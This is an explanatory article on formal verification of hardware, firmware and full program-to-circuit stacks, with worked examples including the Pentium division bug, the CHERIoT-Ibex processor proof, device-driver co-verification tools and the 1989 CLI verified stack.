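# Formal verification beyond hardware: proving hardware and software together, and systems with machine-learning components

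## What does a formal proof about a circuit establish, and how is it found?

Formal verification uses machine-checked mathematical proof to show that a model of a system meets a written specification in every case the model covers. Unlike testing, which runs a system on chosen inputs and compares the results with what its engineers expected, a proof also covers inputs that nobody thought to choose. Chip designers first used the method routinely on single blocks, such as an arithmetic unit or a bus controller. Researchers then extended it to hardware together with the software that runs on it, and they are now working on systems in which one component is a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training on data.

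All of this work relies on assumptions about the interfaces between components. A proof about a program relies on the processor executing instructions correctly, and a proof about the processor relies on the attached memory following a particular protocol. If such an assumption is false, the proof does not apply to the real machine.

### The basic terms

A digital circuit keeps its data in registers. On every tick of a clock, the logic between the registers computes new values from the old ones and from the circuit's inputs. Engineers describe this behavior at the register-transfer level (RTL), usually in a language such as SystemVerilog. A tool can build a state-transition model from that description. The model's states are the possible combinations of register values, its initial states are those the circuit can be in after a reset, and its transition relation links each state to the states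 that can follow it on the next tick. A state is reachable if a chain of transitions leads to it from an initial state.

A specification states precisely what the system must do or must never do. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, while a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. *SMT-based Model Checking of Transition Systems* (Bourke, 2023) illustrates the difference with a heater. "The temperature always stays below 101" is a safety property, and "the temperature eventually exceeds 10 once the heat is on" is a liveness property. Adding a five-minute deadline turns the second into a safety property, because a finite recording can then show a violation. Without a deadline, no finite recording can refute "eventually", so a checker has to find a run that loops forever without the good thing happening.

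An invariant is a property that holds in every reachable state. It is *inductive* if it holds in the initial states and every transition from a state where it holds leads to a state where it also holds. Most of the work in hardware proofs arises because many invariants are not inductive.

A specification can also be a whole model that is more abstract than the design. The design refines the abstract model if the model allows every behaviour of the design. The specification for a single component is usually a contract, which states what the component guarantees if certain assumptions about its surroundings hold. Every such proof relies on a trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for the proof to mean what it appears to mean. This includes the proof checker, the translation from RTL to a formal model, the specification itself and the assumption that the finished silicon behaves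 like the RTL.

### Why hardware came first

Circuits suit formal verification better than most things engineers build. A circuit has a fixed number of registers, so its set of states is finite and an exhaustive search must end, at least in principle. Its clock divides time into discrete steps. Engineers produce the chip from the same RTL they verify, which leaves little room for the model to differ from the product. Manufacturers also have a commercial reason to verify circuits, because they cannot send customers a patch for a wrongly placed transistor.

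In 1994, a division error in the Pentium processor, released the year before, proved costly for Intel. The processor computed two bits of the quotient at a time. At each step it took the next quotient digit q (−2, −1, 0, 1 or 2) from a table indexed by the leading bits of the divisor d and the partial remainder p. The method works as long as the ratio p/d stays between −8/3 and 8/3. Each step replaces p/d by 4(p/d − q), so the table is correct if its digits always keep the new ratio in that interval. For example, if p/d is 2.6, the digit 2 gives 2.4, which is within the interval, but the digit 0 gives 10.4, from which the algorithm cannot recover. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), a study of the chip's transistors under a microscope, traces the fault to a mathematical mistake in the definition of the table, which left out 16 entries. Eleven of the omissions were harmless, but the other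 five entries held 0 where they needed 2.

The fault affected about one division in nine billion, so random testing would have needed billions of divisions to find a single failure. Intel's own testers found it in May 1994, when the chip was already on sale, and the company considered it trivial. In October a number theorist, Thomas Nicely, found that three different Pentium computers gave the wrong value for 1/824633702441. By late December Intel had agreed to replace every faulty chip, at a cost of $475 million. The condition on p/d is an inductive invariant, and a proof can establish it for all 2048 table entries at once. Intel later applied formal methods to the floating-point unit of the Pentium 4.

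### State explosion and the ways round it

A model with n bits of register has 2ⁿ states, so 300 bits give more states than there are atoms in the observable universe. Engineers call this growth state explosion, and it has shaped every method of model checking, which automatically searches all behaviours of a transition model for a violation of a property. A checker can visit the states one by one, but symbolic methods, which use a formula to represent a whole set of states, now dominate practice (Rosemeyer, 2025, *Formal Verification of Capability-Safety in the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor*).

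Suppose a 3-bit counter starts at 0, adds one on each tick and returns to 0 after 5. Three bits can also hold 6 and 7. The counter never reaches those values, but if it did, its logic would take 6 to 7 and 7 to 0. The property to prove is that the counter never holds 7.

One approach computes the set of reachable states using binary decision diagrams (BDDs). A BDD stores a set of states as a graph that tests one bit at a time and merges identical parts, so a very large set may have a small graph. The checker starts with the set {0}, adds all successors to get {0, 1}, then {0, 1, 2}, and continues until it reaches {0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5}, which no transition leaves. Since 7 is not in the set, the property holds. Some functions, including multiplication, have no small BDD, and for these the graph grows too large, as a list of states would.

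Bounded model checking drops the full set and looks for a short failure. The tool copies the circuit's logic k times, once for each clock tick, and writes a single formula:

I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ ¬P(sₖ)

Here I describes the initial states, T the transitions and P the property. A SAT solver then searches for a solution, meaning values that make the Boolean formula true. Any solution is a tick-by-tick trace of the failure, which an engineer can replay. The counter's formula has no solution at any k. But finding no solution up to k = 20 doesn't rule out one at k = 21, unless someone has shown that no new state can first appear that late. All the counter's reachable states appear within five ticks, but in a real design the equivalent number is often unknown or impractically large.

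Induction covers all depths at once. Ordinary one-step induction requires that the initial state is not 7 and that no transition leads to 7 from any other state. The second condition fails because 6 leads to 7. State 6 is unreachable, but nothing in the formula excludes it, so the property, though true, is not inductive.

Two-step induction assumes more, so unreachable states are less likely to make the proof fail. The base case now checks the first two states, 0 and 1, neither of which is 7. The induction step checks whether 7 can follow two consecutive states other than 7. The second of those states would have to be 6, but no state leads to 6, because 5 goes back to 0. The step therefore holds, and the counter never reaches 7. In general, k-induction checks the first k states and then proves that k good states in a row can only be followed by a good state.

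Raising k does not always help. If the counter has an extra input that pauses it, it can stay at 6 for any number of steps before moving to 7, and k-induction fails for every k. Sheeran, Singh and Stålmarck (2000), in *Checking safety properties using induction and a SAT-solver*, solved this by considering only loop-free paths, in which no state occurs twice. This excludes the paused run 6, 6, 6, 7, so depth two works again. They proved that with this restriction the method is complete, meaning that for a finite model it always ends in a proof or an error trace. However, the restriction adds a number of inequalities that grows with the square of the path length, and some designs need paths far too long to handle. Most of the examples they had tried, including real circuit cores at the chip company Xilinx, needed only low depths.

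Instead of increasing k, one can strengthen the property. "Never 6 and never 7" is inductive in a single step. Verification engineers routinely do this by hand. They read the trace from a failed induction, see that it starts in an unreachable state, and add an invariant that excludes that state.

The algorithm IC3, also known as property-directed reachability, automates the search for such invariants. On the counter, it would find that 6 leads to 7, check that 6 is not an initial state and that no other state leads to it, and exclude 6. It then tries to exclude more states with a simpler rule. In binary, 6 is 110, and dropping the last bit gives the rule that the top two bits are never both 1, which excludes both 6 and 7 and is inductive. On a larger design, IC3 keeps a series of sets, each containing at least the states reachable within a given number of steps, and removes states from them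 using one-step checks that work backwards from the bad states. When two successive sets are equal, that set is an inductive invariant, which completes the proof. IC3's queries stay small because it never has to unroll the circuit.

IC3 still runs into state explosion. *Leveraging Datapath Propagation in IC3 for Hardware Model Checking* (2023) reports that its efficiency drops rapidly as the numbers in a design get wider. In *The rIC3 Hardware Model Checker*, Su, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran their tool, which won the 2024 hardware model checking competition, on 840 benchmark problems with an hour and 32 GB of memory for each. Running on a single thread, it solved 606, while the next best engine solved 533. It still has difficulty with designs that contain a lot of arithmetic, because it breaks every number into separate bits. For every answer, it produces either an error trace or a certificate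 that a separate program can check, which keeps the model checker's ten thousand lines of code out of the trusted base.

When automated methods fail, people use proof assistants, programs in which a person writes the proof and the machine checks each step. Intel and AMD have both used them to verify floating-point division, whose correctness is essentially a statement about real numbers and is awkward to express bit by bit. A person can also introduce whatever abstraction the problem needs, so the obstacle becomes human time rather than the number of states. By 1989, a group in Texas had used a proof assistant to build a chain of theorems from programs down to a processor design.

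### Proving that a processor follows its instruction set

A processor has an unusually good specification, its instruction set architecture (ISA), which defines the instructions software can use and what each one does. An ISA is a transition model in which each step executes one instruction. But a pipelined processor works on several instructions at once, each at a different stage, so its registers usually don't match any state of the ISA.

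In *Automatic Verification of Pipelined Microprocessor Control* (1994), Burch and Dill compared a pipelined processor with its ISA by flushing the pipeline. Flushing means feeding the pipeline empty slots, from any starting state, until its unfinished instructions complete. The registers that software can see then hold an ISA state. The pipeline control is correct if flushing and then executing one ISA instruction always gives the same state as running the hardware for one cycle and then flushing. Burch and Dill treated the arithmetic unit as an unknown function that returns equal outputs for equal inputs, so the amount of computation the check needed did not depend on the width of the data. More complicated pipelines were harder to check. According to *Processor Verification Using Efficient Reductions of the Logic of Uninterpreted Functions*, Burch later needed 28 manual case splits for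 a fairly simple processor that starts two instructions at a time.

Industrial teams have tended to divide the problem. *Verifying x86 Instruction Implementations* (2019) describes proofs for an industrial processor that combine separate results about instruction decoding, the internal microcode and the execution units into a statement about whole instructions. Engineers on Arm's ISA-Formal project checked each instruction through the whole pipeline against a machine-readable ISA, but obtained only bounded proofs for their large cores.

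### CHERIoT-Ibex

In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor* (2025), Ploix, Armstrong and colleagues aimed for unbounded proofs on a much smaller core. CHERIoT-Ibex, which Microsoft derived from an existing core called Ibex, is an open-source 32-bit processor for embedded devices. It has a three-stage pipeline and implements RISC-V, an open ISA, with the CHERI security extension.

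CHERI replaces ordinary pointers with capabilities. A capability is a memory address together with the bounds of the region it may access, a set of permissions, and a tag bit that marks it as valid. Software can derive a new capability only from an existing one, and the new one can never have more rights than the one it came from. The whole scheme depends on this rule, called monotonicity, because if the hardware breaks it in some corner case, a program can access another program's memory.

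To save space, the processor compresses the bounds into two 9-bit fields and an exponent, much like a floating-point number. The decoded bounds depend partly on the address, so changing the address can change the bounds. The hardware must check for this whenever an address changes, and clear the tag if the bounds would differ. It also caches two correction values to speed up decoding. The ISA leaves these optimisations to the designer, who can easily make mistakes in them.

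#### From Sail to SystemVerilog

The ISA specification already existed in Sail, a language for describing instruction sets. In 2020 RISC-V International, the body that maintains the standard, adopted a Sail model as its official executable reference. Hardware model checkers do not accept Sail as input, so in an earlier effort on another CHERI processor, Gao and Melham translated the specification by hand. They had time to cover only the cases where instructions succeed, because each instruction can fail in more than a dozen ways.

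Ploix and colleagues instead built a compiler from Sail to SystemVerilog. Its output is a block of logic that stores no state. The block takes the software-visible state, an instruction and any data that memory will return, and computes the state after that instruction. The team first had to edit the Sail text by removing unused extensions, making instruction decompression a separate step, and relaxing a few places where the model was stricter than the English-language standard. Their theorem is therefore about their own version of the specification. They are confident that this version complies with RISC-V, but they have not proved it.

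#### The layers of the proof

They set out to prove that the processor and the Sail specification, started in the same state, produce the same stream of memory reads and writes forever. No model checker could prove such a statement in one piece, so they proved smaller statements and combined them.

The rest of the proof builds on the data invariant that every capability in the core is well formed and has correct cached correction values. The team proved this one block at a time, using contracts: if the capabilities entering a block satisfy the invariant, so do those it stores and those it sends on. Most of these proofs finish almost instantly by k-induction with k = 1 or 2, and the slowest takes about two minutes.

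The next step is to prove that each kind of instruction is correct. As an instruction leaves the execute stage, the test set-up evaluates the Sail logic on the current state and stores the result in a *pipeline follower*, extra logic that carries the result beside the instruction. Whenever the instruction changes a register, the checker compares the change with the stored result. The pipeline doesn't have to be emptied first, as it does in flushing, so the proof covers instructions while they interact. The processor's own stall and flush signals control the follower, which made it easy to build but means that an error in those signals could go undetected.

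*Continuity* properties close this gap by asserting that each instruction starts in the state in which the previous one finished. Let aₙ be the specification's state after n instructions, sₙ the hardware's state at the matching moment, and abs the function that extracts the software-visible part of a hardware state. If abs(sₙ) = aₙ, then correctness of the instruction and continuity together give abs(sₙ₊₁) = aₙ₊₁, and by induction the two sequences agree forever.

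The proof so far relies on abs, which people wrote using the processor's internal signals and could have written wrongly. The memory ports are visible from outside, so the team also proved that between matched states the core sends exactly the memory requests that the specification prescribes, with the right addresses and data and in the right number. They also needed a liveness result, because a processor that hung would never reach another comparison, and every property about the comparisons would then hold vacuously. The liveness result assumes that memory responds within 10 cycles and that a sleeping processor receives an interrupt within a bounded time.

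The match has one deliberate exception, which is that the core sometimes clears a capability's tag where the Sail text would keep it. Clearing a tag removes a right, which is safe, so Ploix and colleagues allowed it and proved equivalence with a correspondingly stricter specification.

#### What the proof turned up

The work exposed around 30 bugs, four of which broke monotonicity. Nearly all were in the capability extensions. The design was still at an early stage, and Ploix and colleagues acknowledge that heavy simulation would have caught some of the bugs.

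- A capability-load instruction with a certain bit set is illegal. The core duly raised an exception but sent the request to memory anyway. If the reply came late enough, it arrived just as another instruction was writing its result, and the hardware merged the two addresses with a bitwise OR. The result was a capability with a new address that had never gone through the bounds check.
- The bounds check on loads and stores subtracted the width of the access from the top of the region. With the top at 0, the subtraction wrapped round to a number near 2³² and accesses outside the region became possible.
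- Permissions are compressed too, and not every combination has an encoding. Because of a small error, removing one particular permission left the capability with more permissions than before.
- After a jump to an address out of bounds, no exception occurs until memory responds. If an interrupt came in that gap, the core saved the out-of-range address without checking it. The designers had left the check out because they believed instruction fetch had already dealt with the case.

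The invariant about data exposed both the merged addresses and the unchecked interrupt. Both faults depend on a slow memory reply coinciding with some other event, which is hard for a tester to arrange without already suspecting the fault. The team also ran the same method on plain Ibex, a production-ready core that had already undergone extensive conventional testing, and found a bug in a memory-protection check, which they did not consider a significant vulnerability.

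#### Where the proof stops

The theorem holds for one configuration of the core. It excludes debug mode, memory bus errors and several control registers, mostly because the Sail specification has little or nothing on them. It also excludes the multiply and divide instructions, for which the team did not attempt conclusive proofs, so it does not rule out a division error like the one that cost Intel $475 million in 1994. Instruction fetch has a separate proof. The theorem does not cover timing, which can leak secrets.

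Part of the argument was also informal. Jasper, a commercial model checker, proved the individual properties, but the final theorem was derived from them on paper, and the agreement of the two initial states was assumed. The trusted base has since become smaller. Ploix reports that in 2025 he used the proof assistant Lean 4 to check that the properties imply equal output streams. lowRISC's *Open Source Correctness Proof for Ibex* describes rerunning the proof for plain Ibex, without capabilities, using only open-source tools, with rIC3 as the model checker. About 900 properties can be proved in under 45 minutes on a good machine, most of them by 1- or 2-induction, and anyone can repeat the run. Since late 2025 Ploix has been working on an equivalent proof for CVA6-CHERI, a larger, application-class core, but he has not yet published the code.

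The assumption that depends most on what happens outside the core is that every tagged capability the processor loads from memory is well formed. Some of the designers' optimisations are sound only if this is true. Ploix and colleagues showed that the processor never stores a malformed capability, which justifies the assumption if nothing else writes to memory. But other hardware on the chip often does, and the researchers note that a faulty device with direct memory access could make the assumption false.

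## How are firmware and the device it drives checked together?

The memory addresses a device writes to usually depend on firmware, the low-level software that sets the device up. Ruling out a harmful write, such as one that would undermine the CHERIoT-Ibex proof, therefore requires examining both the device's circuit and the firmware. Co-verification checks both against a joint specification.

Firmware controls a device mainly through memory-mapped registers, which are device registers that the processor reads and writes as if they were ordinary memory. The device can send an interrupt, a signal that makes the processor pause its current work and run a handler routine. Many devices also use direct memory access (DMA) to read and write main memory themselves once firmware has given them an address and a length.

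Device registers have rules that memory doesn't. *Formal Co-Validation of Low-Level Hardware/Software Interfaces* (Horn, Tautschnig and colleagues, 2013) describes a clock chip on which software must write the number that identifies a field, such as the year, to one address before it can transfer the field's value through another. Software must also set a control bit before it changes the time. A compiler can check that two software modules agree about the functions they share, but no common tool does this for hardware and software. Hardware and software teams work in different languages, and each has its own description of the interface.

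An RTL model of the device advances one clock tick at a time, whereas a model of the firmware advances one instruction at a time and usually doesn't specify how many ticks each instruction takes. Since the processor and the device run at the same time, a joint proof has to cover every order in which their steps can occur. If each takes 20 steps, there are about 138 billion possible orders.

### A length that changes after the check

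Suppose a device copies network packets into a 64-byte buffer. Its register LEN holds the length of the packet, and writing 1 to its register START begins the copy. The firmware does the following:

1. Read LEN.
2. If the value is above 64, reject the packet and stop.
3. Write 1 to START.

The firmware's specification is that it never writes to START unless the length it read was at most 64. The device's specification is that a write to START copies exactly LEN bytes. Engineers could prove that both specifications hold and still miss a buffer overflow, because a second processor on the chip also writes to LEN to report the length of each incoming packet. If it writes 4096 between steps 2 and 3, the device copies 4096 bytes into the 64-byte buffer and overwrites the 4032 bytes that follow it. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use fault.

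Both proofs are correct. The firmware proof concerns the value the firmware read, but the safety of the buffer depends on the value in LEN when the copy starts. The system is safe only if LEN stays the same in between, and neither specification requires this. With a joint model of the firmware, the device and the second processor, we can check that the device never writes past the end of the buffer. Bounded model checking would find the failure within a few steps. One remedy is a lock bit that makes LEN read-only. The firmware has to set it before step 1, because if it set the bit after the check, LEN could already have changed.

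Real designs are much larger than this example. The obvious joint model includes the processor's full RTL, with the firmware stored in its memory, and a model checker would have to copy all of that logic for every clock tick. Researchers have found several ways to avoid this, but they all leave something out.

### Treating a device's commands as instructions

Firmware cannot see most of what happens inside a device. An instruction-level abstraction (ILA) therefore describes a device in the way that an ISA describes a processor. Every command the device accepts counts as an instruction, with a decode condition that identifies the command and a state update that defines its effect on whatever firmware can see. With a lock bit added, the packet device has three instructions:

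| Instruction | Decode condition | State update |
|---|---|---|
| Set length | A write to LEN | If LOCK is 0, LEN takes the written value |
| Set lock | A write to LOCK by the main processor | LOCK takes the written value |
| Start | A write of 1 to START | The first LEN bytes of the packet replace the start of the buffer |

A copy that takes the circuit hundreds of ticks is a single step in this model.

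*Formal Security Verification of Concurrent Firmware in SoCs using Instruction-Level Abstraction* (Huang, Ray and colleagues, 2018) applies the method to secure boot on an industrial chip. Secure boot ensures that each part of the chip runs only firmware whose digital signature a trusted component has verified. On this chip, a module such as a camera unit asks a security engine to verify its firmware. The security engine verifies the firmware in its own secure memory and replies that it is ready. The module's DMA engine then copies the firmware out of that memory.

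Another component on the same on-chip network could forge the "ready" message and include a false address or size. The DMA engine may then read the wrong part of the secure memory, since DMA bypasses the normal access control. To prevent this, the chip tags every message with its sender's hardware identity, and each receiver accepts messages only from senders on its list.

The team turned this design into a program with several threads, meaning parts that run concurrently:

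1. They translated a 14,000-line description of the chip's registers into an ILA of about 9,500 lines of C, with one function for each instruction. They wrote only about 500 of those lines by hand.
2. In the 18,500 lines of firmware, also in C, they replaced every register access with a call to the matching ILA function. This merged firmware and hardware into one program.
3. They gave each firmware program and each interrupt routine its own thread, and added an attacker thread that could send any message at any time. The hardware registers between the threads became shared variables.
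4. They checked the result with Corral, a software verifier that limits how often execution switches between threads and how often each loop repeats. With a limit on switches, a tool can convert the threads into an ordinary sequential program. It guesses the values of the shared variables at each switch, runs the threads one after another, and discards every run in which a guess was wrong.

Without the access control, Corral found the forged message in 46 seconds. With it, Corral took just under an hour and a half to prove that commands between the two components stay intact, and about as long to prove that untrusted components cannot reach the interface registers. Both proofs are bounded, covering up to 12 thread switches and five passes through each loop.

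These times depended on a further simplification. Hardware designers often pack several values into one 32-bit register, and firmware extracts them by shifting and masking bits, which is slow for a solver to analyse. Huang and colleagues replaced each packed register with a set of separate integers. One DMA check then took 134 seconds instead of more than 12 hours, even with the limits raised from 30 switches and five loop passes to 45 and ten. They also planted errors in corner cases of the design. Corral took 68 minutes to find the deepest one, whose trace covered 1,153 lines of source code and 23 register accesses. Without the simplification, it found nothing in 24 hours.

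An ILA leaves out whatever happens during a command. If the packet device rereads LEN halfway through a copy, after the firmware has released the lock, the real device could still overrun its buffer. The ILA omits this behaviour because it treats the whole copy as one step. Ruling it out requires a proof that the RTL refines the ILA. Huang and colleagues derived their ILA from the register description and did not provide that proof. They also analysed the firmware as C source, so their result relies on the compiler and the processors being correct, and they assumed that no component can forge a hardware identity.

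The checks of the DMA settings and the message handling did not include the attacker thread. The proof that untrusted components cannot reach the interface registers partly justifies leaving it out, but that proof covers only 12 switches, while the DMA checks covered 45.

### Unrolling the program instead of the processor

In *Formal Verification of Firmware-Based System-on-Chip Modules*, Villarraga (2016) turns a program's machine code into a circuit called a program netlist. The circuit represents every execution of the program and has one small block of logic for each instruction. Since each block performs a single known instruction, the tool can remove all the processor logic that the instruction doesn't use.

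At a branch, the netlist continues along both paths. Every block has an *active* flag, and a branch passes the flag only to the path that the program takes, so a SAT solver can rule out a whole path by setting one bit. Where two paths meet again, a merge cell selects the state from the active one. Without merging, ten successive if-statements would produce 1,024 paths, but with it the netlist grows roughly in proportion to the number of instructions. The tool adds another copy of a loop's body only if a SAT solver finds that the loop can run again. If the loop is waiting for a device to respond, the user has to supply a limit.

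The netlist preserves the order in which firmware reads and writes device registers, but not the number of clock ticks between these accesses. Order alone is enough when the processor and the device exchange data over a bus with a handshake, in which each side waits for the other. Some designs instead rely on firmware acting on an exact tick, and Villarraga adds timing to the netlist for these. The extension suits simple processors such as the Intel 8051, whose instructions take a predictable number of ticks, but caches and out-of-order execution make that number hard to predict. Villarraga wrote the instruction blocks by hand from the ISA, so the result also depends on the processor following its ISA, which proofs like the one for CHERIoT-Ibex establish.

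### Turning the circuit into C

Other tools translate the hardware into software. *Hardware/Software Co-verification Using Path-based Symbolic Execution* (Mukherjee, Joshi and colleagues, 2020) presents CoVerIF, which converts a circuit's RTL into a C function. The translation keeps every bit, so it retains the detail that an ILA omits. The firmware sets the circuit's inputs and calls the function each time the clock should advance by one tick.

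CoVerIF first removes the code that cannot affect the property, then runs the rest by symbolic execution, which uses symbols instead of numbers and records the conditions that lead down each path. At every branch, CoVerIF uses a SAT solver to check whether the path is still possible, and drops it if not. This helps because firmware usually exercises only a small part of the hardware. For example, when a driver only transmits, the tool can ignore the receiving logic.

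Mukherjee and colleagues tried CoVerIF on an open-source serial port with 1,200 lines of RTL and 528 lines of firmware. The combined program had 247,104 paths, but only 224 of them were possible for a 32-bit transmission. CoVerIF proved the property in 1.1 seconds, while HW-CBMC, an older tool that puts the whole problem into one formula, needed 15 seconds. The hardest case, in which the port sent 64 bits to itself, took CoVerIF 62 seconds and HW-CBMC 410. A larger design combined an 8051 processor with an encryption accelerator and had 3,567 lines of RTL and 734 lines of firmware. The four checks they report for it took between 15 and 68 seconds. They found several bugs in the serial port and one in the larger design, where the circuit that shares out access to memory selected the wrong port and blocked a write. All the proofs are bounded, and both designs are small.

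CoVerIF also avoids the problem of interleaving by letting firmware and hardware take turns. This suits the many designs in which one side prepares data and the other then uses it. Mukherjee and colleagues state that their method does not apply where the two sides really act concurrently. The length-register fault is such a case because it occurs only if something else runs between the check and the start of the copy.

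A Linux network driver had a fault of this kind. To save time under heavy traffic, the driver turned interrupts off and checked for new packets itself. When it found none, it cleared any pending interrupt signals and turned interrupts back on. If a packet arrived just after the last check, the driver cleared that packet's signal along with the rest. The packet then waited until another one arrived, and if none did, the driver never delivered it. The developers fixed the fault by checking once more after clearing the signals.

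Horn and colleagues analysed the faulty driver twice, together with a C model of the network device. In the first model the hardware responded instantly, and the tool found nothing wrong after about seven minutes. The second model ran the hardware's responses and the interrupt handlers as separate threads, up to 18 in all, and the tool found the fault in 29 minutes. To make this feasible, the team limited the device to eight buffers of at most two bytes each. They took their device models from QEMU, a program that emulates whole computers. The team also found bugs in QEMU's models of two other devices that were unrelated to the drivers, which shows that a hand-written device model can be faulty, just like the firmware it is meant to test.

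Translating circuits into C also lets hardware engineers use tools built for software. *Bridging Hardware and Software Formal Verification* (Chien, 2024) describes Btor2C, which turns a circuit into a C program with equivalent behaviour. On more than 1,400 hardware problems, software verifiers found violations that established hardware tools had missed and solved dozens of problems that no hardware tool had solved. A second tool, CPV, turns C programs into circuits and came sixth of 26 in one category of the 2024 software verification competition. Neither tool checks a device together with its firmware, but the results suggest that a joint model, written as either a C program or a circuit, could be checked with solvers from both fields.

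### Taking scenarios from tests

*HIVE* (Jayasena and Mishra, 2023) keeps the full RTL and the compiled firmware, and divides the problem into scenarios, such as reading a block from a memory card. An engineer writes one ordinary test for each scenario. HIVE simulates the test and records every signal. It then proposes treating signals that never changed as constants and excluding the conditions that lead to controller states the test never entered. It checks each proposal against the full model before using it. Finally, it replaces the test's data with symbols and compares every hardware module with a specification. To verify a 64-bit adder, for instance, an engineer needs only the test 2 + 3 = 5, because the symbolic run covers all 2¹²⁸ pairs of inputs.

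The two researchers tried this on four systems built around a small RISC-V processor. Without hints, the solver ran out of time on every scenario. With hints, it finished all of them on an ordinary Apple M1 computer:

| System | Lines of hardware and firmware | Scenarios | Minutes to find hints, per scenario | Minutes to check, per scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted data logger | 4,371 | 6 | 13–21 | 19–32 |
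| Elliptic-curve accelerator | 4,999 | 4 | 28–47 | 207–242 |
| Display controller | 5,022 | 11 | 17–29 | 21–42 |
| Disk controller | 5,628 | 5 | 34–43 | 255–274 |

HIVE exposed a bug in the display controller's driver that set the screen coordinates wrongly, and the researchers confirmed the fix on a physical display.

HIVE's guarantees apply only to the scenarios that someone thought to test, and they depend on a specification that an engineer writes by hand for each scenario. Within a scenario, HIVE covers data values that no tester would try. But if nobody writes a test in which a second processor changes LEN at the wrong moment, HIVE will not check for that fault.

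### A driver proof without a bound

Drivers are a natural target for co-verification. *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (Zhao, Tanaka and colleagues, 2025) attributes most of the 1,057 security vulnerabilities reported for Linux between 2018 and 2022 to driver bugs. Earlier teams verified drivers mostly for simple devices such as serial ports. One team that verified a disk driver had to write it in assembly language because the restricted form of C the team used could not express direct access to device registers.

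Zhao and colleagues verified a driver for a widely used gigabit Ethernet controller. They wrote it in Pancake, a small language they designed for this purpose. Its data consists entirely of machine words, and every operation has one defined meaning. Pancake's compiler has a machine-checked proof that the compiled program performs the same inputs and outputs as the source.

The proof treats the device as a set of contracts, one for each kind of register access. For one register, the driver may write only a single fixed value, while a read may return any 32-bit number. The driver must therefore work for every value the contract allows the device to return. A translator converts the driver and its contracts into the input language of Viper, an automatic program verifier. Viper handles loops with invariants, so the result holds for any number of packets, unlike the bounded checks by Corral and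 CoVerIF.

Viper proved that the driver accesses only valid device addresses and writes only permitted values. It also proved that the driver follows the operating system's protocol for passing packets, that it preserves the address and length of each packet it handles, and that its sending and receiving parts do not access each other's data. The proof does not show that the driver eventually processes every packet that arrives, which is the property the Linux driver violated.

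The verification took about three person-months. A team member with no previous verification experience translated the driver from C and then verified it. The translated driver has 411 lines, compared with 351 for the C version. The annotations, the device model and the model of the operating system's interface add another 1,247 lines, about three for each line of driver code. A full check takes around 20 minutes on a laptop. In tests, the verified driver handled the same traffic as the C version and used about 10% more processor time.

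The trusted base is still considerable. It includes Viper and the translator, which has about 7,000 lines and has not been verified. The compiler's theorem covers programs that start at a single main function, but the operating system calls this driver at several entry points. No single theorem yet connects what Viper proved about the source to the binary that runs. The proof also assumes that neighbouring parts of the operating system follow the packet protocol.

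The driver's proof relies most directly on the 391-line device model, which the team based on the controller's documentation. If the documentation is wrong, or the circuit departs from it in some corner case, the driver can satisfy every contract and still fail. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that further assurance would require verifying the device hardware.

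## How is one theorem built from the program down to the circuit?

A proof that the Ethernet controller's circuit satisfies the device model used by Zhao and colleagues would combine with their driver proof into one theorem about the driver and the circuit. That theorem would not depend on the controller's documentation being right. Several groups have combined proofs in this way for the layers between a program and the processor that runs it.

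### Joining the proofs

A trace is the sequence of inputs and outputs that an observer can see from outside a system. If Tr(X) is the set of traces that X can produce, the combined theorem follows from three inclusions:

Tr(circuit running the binary) ⊆ Tr(ISA running the binary) ⊆ Tr(source program) ⊆ Tr(specification)

A processor proof establishes the first inclusion, a compiler proof the second and a proof about the program the third. Together they imply that the specification allows every trace of the circuit running the binary. The ISA and the source language appear only in the intermediate steps, so their descriptions are not part of the trusted base. A mistake in the ISA model either makes one of the neighbouring proofs fail or leaves the combined result valid.

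This works only if both neighbours use the same formal text. Suppose a source language defines shifting a 32-bit number left by 32 places as giving 0. The compiler's developers use an ISA model whose shift instruction does the same, so they translate the operation into that one instruction and prove the translation correct. The processor's designers prove their circuit correct against a different model, in which the instruction uses only the lowest five bits of the shift amount. Those bits are all 0 in the number 32, so the instruction shifts by 0 places, and a program that shifts 1 by 32 places gets 1 instead of 0.

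Both proofs are correct, but the two inclusions use different models of the ISA, so they can't be chained. If the compiler's developers had used the designers' model, their proof would have failed at this instruction, and they would have added a test for large shift amounts.

ISA models written for different purposes differ. Gruetter, Bourgeat and Chlipala (2024) note that models used to verify software typically leave out the configuration registers and the firmware handlers that emulate unsupported instructions. On a chip without a multiplier, for example, a multiply instruction can raise an exception, and a handler then computes the product. On such a chip, a compiler proof that treats multiplication as an ordinary instruction depends on the handler as well as the circuit. The CHERIoT-Ibex team edited the official RISC-V model before using it, so a compiler proof based on the unedited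 model would need a further proof to connect the two versions.

Trace inclusion alone also permits a circuit that never responds, so ruling out a hang requires a separate liveness proof, as it did for CHERIoT-Ibex.

### The first verified stack

In *A Mechanically Verified Language Implementation*, Moore (1988) argued that the proof of each level has to build on what was proved about the level below, so verifying components one at a time was not enough. *Special Issue on System Verification* (Bevier, Hunt and colleagues, 1989) described the stack that Moore and his colleagues built at Computational Logic, Inc. (CLI) in Austin, Texas. Its four verified components were the gate-level design of a processor called FM8502, an assembler and linker for a language called Piton, a compiler for a small relative of Pascal, and a simple operating system kernel.

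The team defined each machine or language by an interpreter, a mathematical function that takes a state and a number of steps and returns the resulting state. Moore proved that running a Piton program in the Piton interpreter gives the same global data as compiling it into a memory image, running that image in the FM8502 interpreter and decoding the data from the result. Warren Hunt had proved that the processor's gates implement the same FM8502 interpreter, so Moore's theorem extended down to the gates.

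The theorem applies only if the Piton program finishes without an error. Each of Piton's 65 instructions has a precondition. For example, the instruction that adds natural numbers needs two natural numbers on top of the stack, and their sum must fit in a machine word. If a program breaks a precondition, the theorem no longer covers what the processor does, so the proof about the program has to rule this out. Moore and his colleagues did this for a routine that adds numbers too long for a single word, proving that it computes the right sum, changes no other data and causes no errors.

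Nobody could manufacture FM8502 because some of its gates fed an unrealistic number of other gates, and commercial fabrication tools could not handle the design. The proof was still valid because it concerned the gates' logic, not the electrical load on them. In 1991 Hunt and Bishop Brock developed a formal language for describing hardware and used it to design and verify a new processor, FM9001, which the chipmaker LSI Logic fabricated. Moore then changed the part of the assembler that generates machine code and proved that part again. The compiler above it did not have to change because Piton had stayed the same.

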